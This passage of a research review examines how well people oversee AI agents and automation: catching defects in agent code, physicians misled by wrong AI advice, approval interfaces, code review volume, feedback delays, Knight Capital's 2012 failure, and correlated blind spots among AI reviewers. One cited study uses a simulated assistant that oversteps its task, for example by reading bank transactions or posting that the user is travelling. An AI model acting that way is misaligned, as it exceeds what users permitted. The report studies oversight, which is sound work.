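Beginner programmers resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the increase with skill was statistically significant. People who often handed multi-step work to an AI agent were not detectably better at finding its mistakes than people who rarely did.

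The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants resolved the billing error, but only one of 12 noticed that the agent's code merged back-to-back classes when it should have merged only overlapping ones.

### Where the checking fell short

Participants did at least one further check after the pass in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 23 of these, the extra checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to look over its code. In 40, participants examined a risk that came from the requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed it in two more tasks without a targeted test, for a total of 28.

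In most of the failures, therefore, participants never produced output that exposed the defect. Students in the juice factory had a decisive cue on the screen and rarely used it, whereas these participants had to create the cue themselves and usually understood it once they had. Someone who designs a test for a particular mistake generally knows what answer to expect, which makes a wrong answer easier to recognise. In five cases, however, participants exposed the defect but did not realise what the output meant.

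Results improved between the rounds, although participants checked just as often.

| Silent-defect tasks in which participants... | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| checked beyond the required pass | 92% | 91% |
| examined a risk from the requirements | 50% | 63% |
| produced evidence that revealed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| resolved it | 28% | 51% |

After adjusting for task difficulty, Dissanayake and colleagues found significant improvements in recognising and resolving defects, but not in the earlier steps. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. One participant had felt sure of all three first-round solutions, learned that one had failed, and began to suspect traps. Learning the results may therefore have helped, but practice may have too, since no group did the second round without seeing the results of the first.

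### After a visible failure

The overall comparison showed no sign that participants checked more carefully for a while after the agent had obviously failed. They caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison is less sensitive than it looks, because each participant met the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, so half of the "before" tasks fell in the second round, when everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

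Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that directly followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. (The combined total, 13 of 35 or 37%, is one defect short of the 40% in the overall comparison.) The researchers suggest that a visible failure revived people's attention and that a single success let it lapse again.

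The difference was statistically significant and remained so after adjusting for task difficulty. But the 11 tasks came from six people. Even if each task counts as independent, the true catch rate after a gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 41%, and the rate directly after a failure anywhere from 29% to 71%. Fading alertness also doesn't fully explain the result, because it should return people to roughly their 39% catch rate before any failure, not lower it to 9%. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to chance or to those six people. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

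### Doctors given wrong suggestions

Researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial in 2025 in which they put deliberate errors into an AI system's medical advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's original suggestions, which were free of errors, and the other half could consult a set with errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group chose to consult the suggestions, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

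Physicians with error-free suggestions chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed set. This gap understates the effect of the errors, because half of the suggestions in the flawed set were sound. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with a planted error (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). That isn't quite the rate at which physicians caught errors, since a physician who never opened the suggestion could also be right.

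The comparison group had correct advice on every case, so the difference between the groups combines the loss of helpful advice with the harm of misleading advice. The trial does not show whether a physician with wrong advice does worse than one who works alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first on their own and then after seeing an AI's answer. The researchers did not plant the AI's mistakes. With the AI's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the AI offered a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these (65%).

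The AI displayed sources with each answer, and physicians judged whether any of them supported it. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they saw no support for the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source supported it. The sources seemed to be further evidence, but the system that gave the wrong answer had also selected them. Supportive sources were not assigned at random, and a physician already leaning towards the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously, so the comparison may overstate how much the sources themselves misled people.

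*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports another randomised trial, which tested a way to direct physicians' attention to doubtful advice. Two groups, totalling 72 physicians with AI training, worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of the cases for both groups. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score and a coloured traffic light calculated from ratings by three other language models. That group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

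The traffic light did some of the identification for the physician by marking a particular suggestion as doubtful, unlike the mismatch warnings in the juice factory, which had not helped. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

### Approving an agent's actions

Many AI agents ask permission before they send a message, spend money or share a file. The user must then notice the occasional request that should not go ahead, even though it may look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can spot the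 problem only by connecting the request with the earlier step.

Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces, judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The first interface gave a short description of the requested action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instruction and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third and combined them into a statement of what the action would do, such as sending a file built from raw invoice rows to the auditor.

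| Interface | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 s |
| Exact details | 57% | 10% | 23 s |
| Instruction and full log | 68% | 13% | 39 s |
| Instruction and summary of consequences | 76% | 14% | 33 s |

As the evidence improved, participants refused more requests of both kinds, safe and unsafe, but they also got better at telling them apart. If a refusal counts as reporting a fault, d′ rises from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the summary. Even an ideal observer could not have caught many of the problems that participants missed with the short description, because the evidence was not on the screen, so those misses were not lapses of attention. Missing evidence does not explain the errors of participants with the full log, who still approved about a third of the unsafe requests.

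Whether the summary improved on the log is less certain. After adjustment, participants with the summary approved unsafe requests at a rate 7.9 percentage points lower, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Where the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 requests. A single sentence may be too short to describe such a chain.

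In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as trying to read bank transactions or to post publicly that the user was travelling.

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. For a second group, an AI model screened the actions first and passed on only 10, including all seven cases of overreach. Overreach therefore made up 70% of the actions this group saw, compared with 39% in the first group, yet they blocked slightly less of it (53.9%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that seeing a higher share of overreach made people more suspicious.

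A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40% of the agent's overreach. They mostly chose to have the agent ask each time, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach it asked about. Yan added extra participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so comparisons with the other groups are less reliable. People in all three groups felt they had a lot of control.

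Participants who approved overreach had not always failed to detect it. Most let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call the user had not requested but might well have welcomed. When that call is excluded, participants who decided on every action still approved about a third of the overreach. Some of those approvals may also have been deliberate, since a person can reasonably accept $12 travel insurance.

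Errors were much more common in these experiments than they would be with a good AI system. In the coding experiment, two-thirds of the agent's first versions were wrong. Rarer errors would probably be harder to catch, as the older monitoring experiments suggest, and a larger share of refusals would be mistaken. If 10 of every 10,000 requests were unsafe and people refused at the same rates as Hossain and colleagues' summary group, they would stop about eight unsafe requests and turn down about 1,400 legitimate ones. Few users would keep refusing that often. Most would probably require stronger evidence before refusing, and so would miss more unsafe requests.

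### Twice as many code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed ordinary work at a medium-sized software company, covering 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double its engineers' output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged into the product. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

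Human review did not keep up with the company's pull requests, which roughly tripled in number while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of all pull requests on which human reviewers left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without a comment stayed at about half. Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose to roughly nine times its earlier level.

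Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and the AI reviewers may have caught many of the faults that people would once have caught. But a revert happens only after someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it, so the share of reverts does not reflect faults that everyone misses.

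The revert rate can stay level while quality falls, because developers revert only the faults they notice. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 merged changes used to be faulty, and that developers noticed and reverted 20 of them. If 60 in 1,000 are now faulty but developers notice only a third, they will still revert 20. The revert rate remains 2%, but the number of faults left in the product has risen from 10 to 40 per 1,000 changes. Aviation incident files also leave out the faults that nobody noticed.

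He and colleagues add that reverts miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that developers may have given AI the safer changes. The heaviest use of AI also came near the end of the study, and software faults can take a long time to surface. Missed faults might also show up as later bug fixes. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6 times per developer, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. That could mean that the new code had more bugs or that AI had made it easier to fix old ones, and the researchers could not tell which from the data. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature, but the researchers could not tell whether a fix concerned the same code.

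The decline in human review is weaker in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports an analysis of software from 224 organisations. Among changes with no trace of AI use, about 80% were reviewed by a person other than the one who submitted them. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such a trace. This gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, so it may be due to a few people who submit many AI-written changes.

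### Whether overseeing erodes the skills it needs

All these experiments test people on a single occasion. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) consider the effects of overseeing AI over months or years. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". To catch an agent's mistakes, a person needs to know the subject, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about it, and long use of AI gives people less practice at all three. They therefore expect overseers to become less capable as agents become more capable. This extends Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants to AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies often train models on human feedback, so poor oversight could also affect the next generation of agents.

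Their position paper reports no new experiment. It cites studies that linked heavy use of AI or other automation to lost skills, weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. One found initial evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The paper also describes experienced developers who took shortcuts when supervising coding agents, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests, and users who tired of approval requests and stopped reading them closely.

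Much of this evidence is about people who hand a task to AI. It is reasonable to infer that the same thing happens to people who spend their time checking AI's work, since both groups do less of the work themselves. The argument also combines lapses of attention with losses of ability. A developer who approves a change without reading it may still be able to find the fault, and might do so if asked to look carefully. There is good experimental evidence that attention lapses when automation seems reliable, but much less evidence that supervising AI agents causes a lasting loss of skill.

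In the coding experiment, better programmers caught more silent defects, which supports one step in the argument. If supervising agents eroded programming skill, detection would probably suffer. But participants with more experience of agents did no worse than the others, and the group improved between rounds. Neither result is strong evidence against Mitchell and colleagues, because people who use agents often may have started out more skilled, and an hour of practice with feedback is weak evidence about years of work without it. One person interviewed before the experiment reported that their coding was "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything.

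Kessel and Wickens's tracking experiments offer indirect support, since people who had first controlled the system by hand became better monitors than those who had only watched. This shows that doing a task can build the skill to supervise it, but it doesn't show that supervising destroys a skill someone already has. Researchers could test the stronger claim by randomly assigning skilled programmers to write code or supervise an agent for several months, then giving both groups the same silent defects. If those who wrote code caught 57% of the defects and the supervisors caught 39%, the rates for advanced and intermediate programmers in the coding experiment, a trial with one defect per person would need nearly 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

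Without waiting for such a trial, Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build deliberate pauses into agents' work, and employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and make sure they keep using their underlying skills. Regular programming practice could be worthwhile for people who check code even if supervision does no lasting harm, because many of them may never have had enough skill to find the harder defects.

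## How the speed of feedback changes what a human can catch

A pilot with a false airspeed reading may have a minute or two to deal with it, while a programmer who approves faulty code may not hear about the fault for months. These cases differ in three intervals. The hidden time runs from a fault to the first evidence of it that an operator could see. The response window runs from that evidence to the last moment when action can prevent the harm. The outcome delay runs from a person's decision to when they learn whether it was right.

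A fault can stay hidden for a long time and then leave little time to respond. At Puerto Plata, an insect may have blocked the probe days before the takeoff exposed the fault, and the crew then had only a few minutes to respond to it.

### A deadline for the operator

A person can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < response window

The time to act includes the time the system takes to respond. The condition does not include the time before any instrument shows the fault, but that time can use up the response window. If a leak will empty a tank in 100 minutes and no instrument shows it for the first 10, the operator has 90 minutes left.

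All the numbers in this table are invented illustrations.

| Fault | Hidden time | Response window | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False airspeed in a climb | 10 s | 90 s | 20 + 40 + 10 = 70 s | 20 s to spare |
| Leaking coolant tank | 10 min | 90 min | 30 + 20 + 30 = 80 min | 10 min to spare |
| AI agent attaches the wrong file to an email | None | 1 min | 37 min just to notice | Too late |
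| Software error in customers' invoices | 5 months | Minus 4 months | 1 week | Harm came first |

If 70 seconds is an average and crews' times vary around it with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, about one crew in six will exceed the 20 seconds to spare in the cockpit. Real crews may also need longer than 70 seconds on average. The airline pilots in the A320 simulator took an average of 43 seconds to level off after a silent airspeed fault, and finishing an airspeed checklist takes minutes. Flying a known attitude and power setting lengthens the response window, so pilots can finish the diagnosis afterwards.

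The plant operator in the table reads the tank level every half hour, so noticing the leak can take up to 30 minutes. Diagnosis and repair take another 50, so the operator has to check at least every 40 minutes to be sure of acting in time. This limit applies no matter how rare leaks are. The square-root rule for sampling, by contrast, allows longer gaps as faults become rarer, because it assumes that harm builds up steadily, with no deadline for acting. A slow response from the system can also use up the available time. Brehmer (1989), in *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems*, notes that in some industrial processes the effects of a control action may not be apparent until hours later. If the tank's backup supply took an extra hour to arrive, even an operator who noticed the leak at once would be too late.

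An agent that works faster than a person can read creates a growing backlog. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents already produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, though they give no measured speeds. Suppose an agent takes an action every two seconds and logs 100 words about each, and its overseer reads 250 words a minute. Each log entry then takes 24 seconds to read. If the agent attaches the wrong file in its hundredth action, 200 seconds in, the overseer finishes reading that entry nearly 37 minutes later. For the two-hundredth action, the lag would be twice as long. If the agent had to wait for approval before each action, the overseer could always step in before a mistake took effect, but reviewing ten minutes' worth of the agent's actions would take two hours.

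In the invoicing example, a programmer merges faulty code in January, wrong invoices go out from February, and the first customer complains in June. The response window is negative because the harm began four months before anyone had evidence of it. Faster diagnosis in June would limit further harm, but only earlier evidence, such as a test that exposed the error in January, could have prevented the first wrong invoice.

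### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares when its automatic order router failed on 1 August 2012. The US securities regulator's order in the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), traces the failure to a change made seven years earlier.

The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. One of its old functions, Power Peg, counted the shares already traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere, which left Power Peg with no way of stopping. The defect stayed hidden because Knight did not retest the function and nobody ran it.

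In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. On seven servers the setting started the new function, but on the eighth it started Power Peg.

After the market opened at 9:30, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders over about 45 minutes. These orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other stocks that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

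The first evidence had appeared at 8:01, when orders for pre-market trading triggered automatic emails containing the router's name and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system sent 97 of these emails to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Staff therefore had 89 minutes to respond, probably long enough to take the router out of service. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. The SEC does not say how many harmless messages the same people received, so it is hard to judge how alarming these would have looked at the time.

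When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly find the cause. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the account's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. No person could have acted that fast, but an automatic block linked to the limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately.

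The technology team then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg started on those servers too. Undoing an update is a reasonable guess when a system fails on the update's first day, but here it removed the correct code, much as a crew might switch off the only correct display.

Knight also had redundant evidence that it did not use. Another part of its system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this information to the router. The SEC criticises Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Because 212 orders went in and millions came out, this comparison would have exposed the fault within moments.

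Knight's losses grew by the minute after the market opened, so there was no single deadline for stopping them. The total was roughly the rate of loss multiplied by the time taken to notice, understand and act. At $10 million a minute, disconnecting the router before diagnosing the fault would have been much cheaper. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

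Knight had already received some fast feedback in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate real quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. An organisation can thus learn from a quick and expensive result how to prevent one particular fault, yet remain unprepared for the next.

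### Controlling something that answers late

Experiments on delayed feedback mostly test control rather than fault detection. People try to control a simulated process whose responses arrive late, using instruments that all work. These experiments are still relevant to monitoring because an operator who misjudges a delay will expect the wrong readings.

In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder used a simulated forest fire. Participants sent firefighting units across a map while the fire kept spreading, so they had to allow for its growth during the journey. In Brehmer's earlier experiments, people quickly learned to cope with travel time by sending many units at once. They had considerable trouble with dead time, the pause between an order and the start of any response, and with late reports from the units, possibly because people can watch a unit travel but have to infer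 the other two delays.

Brehmer and Nählinder then tested how precisely people allow for a delay they can see. Ten students fought some fires that needed one unit and others that needed four, and sent an average of 3.2 units to the first kind and 4.2 to the second. Many had moved their units around the map before the fire started. In a second experiment with 40 students, those who could not move units in advance did not send different numbers to the two kinds of fire, and they performed worse than those who could. Brehmer and Nählinder infer that people had not learned the delay and placed units in advance so that they would not have to. Plant operators and agent overseers could similarly prepare a backup supply or a way to undo changes before they need it.

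A long dead time, the delay before a process responds to a change, can hide a faulty instrument. Suppose an operator turns up a heater and the liquid takes 40 minutes to start warming. Until then, a stuck thermometer and a working one will show the same reading. To tell them apart, the operator has to know how long the dead time is and look again when it ends.

People often forget actions they have already taken when the effects are delayed. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 rounds of the Beer Distribution Game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers bought four cases of beer a week at first, then eight a week from the fifth week on. Each player had to keep enough beer in stock, but new orders took at least four weeks to arrive.

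The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with the same limited information. As orders passed up the chain, the swings grew, and factory orders reached an average peak of 32 cases a week. Sterman fitted each player's decisions to a formula that can be written as

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × beer on the way)

Here a is how strongly the player reacts to a shortage, and b is the share of the beer on the way that the player takes into account. The best value of b was 1, and the average was 0.34. Suppose a player is 20 cases short with 20 already on the way. Those 20 will cover the shortage, so the player needs to order only enough to meet demand. A player who counts a third of the beer on the way and tries to close the whole gap will order about 13 cases too many, and may do so again the following week.

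Most players blamed outside events for the swings, although customer demand had changed only once. Sterman analyzed only 11 of about 48 games because the others had too many bookkeeping errors, and the players who kept accurate records may have been better than average at the game.

Fu and Gonzalez, by contrast, found that performance in the same game improved significantly with practice. Paich and Sterman (1992), in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, help explain how this can fit with Sterman's findings. They had 122 students, mostly future managers, launch a new product in a simulated market up to five times, for ten simulated years each time. Average results improved, but word of mouth and slow replacement sales, which make a market boom and then collapse, hurt experienced players as much as beginners. Practice seems to have taught players what numbers to expect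 in this simulation more than how such markets work.

The form of the feedback also matters. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (1993) notes that earlier studies of changing tasks had found no improvement in performance when people saw only their results. In its own experiment with simulated software projects, people did best with cognitive feedback, which explains how parts of a task are related, and next best with guidance in advance. An overseer may therefore learn more from an explanation of why a fault was missed than from a count of misses.

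Short, constant delays are easier to adapt to. *Visuomotor adaptation and savings to constant and varying visual feedback delays* describes driving simulators in which the car responds late to the steering wheel. Drivers stray from their lane at first but improve with practice, and when the delay is removed, they steer worse than before the experiment. They see their error continuously and can keep correcting it, unlike a reviewer who hears about one decision months later.

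### When experience produces skill

The delay before an outcome is known matters most for the next decision. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long held opposing views of expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain regular cues to what is happening, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

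Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both conditions, because infections have early signs and a nurse soon learns which babies were ill. People who pick individual stocks don't meet the first, because a share's price already reflects any public information that could predict it. The paper reviews other people's research, so it gives no figure for how quick the feedback has to be.

Attitude and power give pilots regular cues to a false airspeed reading, but the fault is so rare that almost all practice has to come from simulators. A person who reviews AI-written code gets plenty of practice, but often learns late or never whether an approval was right. The cues in code review may also be less regular, because an updated model may make different mistakes.

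When feedback is poor, experience can make people more confident but no more skilled. Kahneman and Klein write that professionals such as intelligence analysts may get ample feedback on short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success with short-term judgements can then make them overconfident about long-term ones. A code reviewer could become overconfident in the same way after quickly learning to spot code that crashes but seldom hearing about code that quietly produces wrong results.

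Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. An overseer's feedback misleads in a milder way. Months can pass without a complaint after a bad approval, just as they would after a good one. The overseer may also never find out whether a refused action would have been harmless.

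The longer outcomes take to arrive, the more decisions a reviewer also makes before learning of a bad habit. For example, a hypothetical reviewer who makes 10 decisions a day and first hears of a certain kind of mistake after 85 working days will have made 850 decisions by then.

*The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* tested the effect of delay on a much simpler skill, sorting items into categories. In one experiment, people were right 82% of the time with immediate feedback and 74% of the time with deferred feedback. The real gap was probably larger, because the researchers excluded 17 people from the deferred group and only three from the immediate group for not reaching a minimum standard.

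*Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) reports two experiments with a simulated service firm. An earlier report of this work, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, found that longer delays led people to favour strategies with quick returns, even when others were far better in the long run. Random variation in results hurt learning only when delays were short. If the same bias affects people who oversee AI, they will tend to approve too quickly, because they see the time saved immediately but the missed faults much later.

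Rahmandad and Gary also found that managers trusted their existing beliefs more than other participants did, and performed worse when the task did not match those beliefs. *What makes dynamic strategic problems difficult?* (Rahmandad, Denrell and Prelec, 2021) tested several explanations for poor performance in tasks of this kind and concluded that it came from people's behavioural difficulties, rather than from the trouble even a rational learner would have in a complex environment with late and noisy evidence.

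### How speed should affect the main findings

People who watch reliable automation miss many of its rare failures. They should miss fewer when results are quick and clear, and more when results are late, because a miss looks like a success until the result arrives. This is mostly inference, since the gauge-monitoring experiments did not compare different feedback speeds. The closest data come from the coding experiment, in which people resolved more silent defects after seeing their first results, though practice may explain the improvement. Even instant feedback can't remove the problem, because operators learn nothing about a fault that has not yet happened. They could learn from planted test faults if the answers were revealed promptly.

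When an agent acts quickly, faults that are rare per action can still occur often. If one action in 10,000 is faulty and the agent acts every two seconds, a fault occurs about every five and a half hours. An overseer who could read every action would see faults often enough to stay suspicious. The overseer in the earlier illustration can read only one action in 12, so they would see one fault in about 67 hours of reading.

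Lapses of attention during a long watch depend more on whether someone must watch continuously than on when results arrive. Experiments have found that monitoring gets worse within half an hour, and this probably also applies to someone following an agent's log in real time. A reviewer with days to spare can take breaks, which should reduce or prevent these lapses, though this is also an inference. Breaks should not remove the decline that Bailey and Scerbo found over several sessions as people got used to a reliable system, because a rested person may still think checking is pointless. Regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked less after repeated successes and when they were in a hurry.

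In the juice factory study, fast feedback weakened students' reliance on a practised source slowly and did not remove it. The students learned within minutes that they had failed, yet most of those who lost the colours they had practised with were still failing in the third round. Slower feedback should strengthen this habit, because people would use the familiar source many more times before learning that it was wrong. The managers who held on to unsuitable beliefs in Rahmandad and Gary's experiments give this inference some support, although those experiments did not involve a faulty display.

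Slow reframing is the hardest of these to predict, because a longer response window and a longer outcome delay should have opposite effects. A longer window reduces time pressure and probably stress, which should make it easier to find a new explanation. But when evidence arrives long after its cause, more explanations fit it, and the beer game players generally chose one that left out their own decisions. Ample time also does not guarantee reframing. The Aeroperu crew had about half an hour and still relied on false altitudes. Paich and Sterman's students could take as long as they liked over each decision and could stop between attempts, but they did not learn to handle the stronger feedback effects. Still, it is reasonable to infer from the research on stress that extra time usually helps.

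### What a slower setting allows

These predictions may be too pessimistic about slow work, because its overseer can pause an agent, run it again on a copy of the data, ask a colleague and undo the result. A pilot can't stop the aircraft in mid-air or fly the last minute again with a different display switched off. A pause extends the response window by however long it lasts. In the earlier illustration, holding outgoing emails for an hour would extend the window from one minute to 61, so the overseer who needs 37 minutes to reach the mistake would have 24 left to stop the message.

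Reruns are especially useful for identification because a programmer can reproduce a fault many times, changing one thing at a time until the cause is clear. A slow setting also leaves time to look for explanations that nobody has considered. Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, in which team members imagine that their plan has already failed and spend two minutes writing down why. The method relies on evidence that people produce more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. Before approving an agent's work, reviewers could similarly assume that it contains a serious fault and list where it might be.

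These advantages help only if people use them. Participants in the coding experiment could rerun the code and question the agent as often as they liked, but still missed most of the silent defects. Knight could have disconnected its router at any point during the 45 minutes. A second opinion is also less useful if both people check less, as they did in the chemical plant experiment.

Reversal also has limits. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it, and some harm cannot be undone, such as sending private data to a stranger. After several months, other code may depend on the faulty part, which makes removing it riskier. In the invoicing example, reverting the code in June would stop new errors, but the company would still have to find and correct four months of invoices.

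## Whether AI systems give their overseers independent signals

An overseer with days to spare can collect more evidence about an AI agent's work than a pilot can about an airspeed. The overseer may have the model's answer, its written reasoning, test results and a review by a second model. These four signals are much better than one only if they tend to go wrong separately. Pitot probes can fail this way, since an insect in the captain's probe doesn't block the first officer's. But if a model misreads a request, the same mistake can appear in its answer, its explanation and any tests it writes. A second model trained on similar text may also misread the request in the same way.

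### Three reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose that three reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1% of faults. Now suppose that 5% of faults are of a kind that none of the three can see. For each reviewer still to miss 10% overall, each must miss about 5.3% of the other faults. Together they miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

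or about 5%, fifty times as many as before. Adding reviewers with the same blind spot can't bring the figure below 5%.

| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

The first row is the same in both columns, so testing reviewers one at a time cannot reveal the blind spot. Testers have to give all the reviewers the same faults and count how many they all miss. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of faults get past all three reviewers, testers would need to plant about 3,000 faults that resemble real ones, and at least one reviewer would have to catch each fault.

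A weak reviewer with different blind spots can help more than several strong ones. The programmers in the coding experiment resolved 39% of the silent defects. If a person caught faults at that rate, independently of the models, adding that person to the three reviewers would cut the share of faults that every reviewer misses from 5% to about 3%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because faults that all three models miss may also be harder than average for a person.

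### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately and a voting rule compares the results. The method is only as reliable as promised if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

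Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and checked the outputs against those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

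Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 127 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from California failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same test.

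About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case when checking for this. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, or that compilers and testing remove individual slips and leave the shared misunderstandings. The second explanation would also apply to AI-written code, since automatic tests often remove the obvious errors before a person sees the code.

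Voting would still have helped a great deal. An average version failed on about 700 tests in a million. The counts of joint failures imply that at least two versions in an average group of three would have failed on about 37 tests in a million, compared with about one if failures were independent. The figure of 37 may be too pessimistic, because two failing versions do not always produce the same wrong output, and a voter could detect that all three outputs differ.

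The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Some advocates of N-version programming criticized it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had misdescribed their work. They had concluded only that estimates of the method's reliability must allow for shared errors, and they accepted that the method might still work. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli went further, arguing that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

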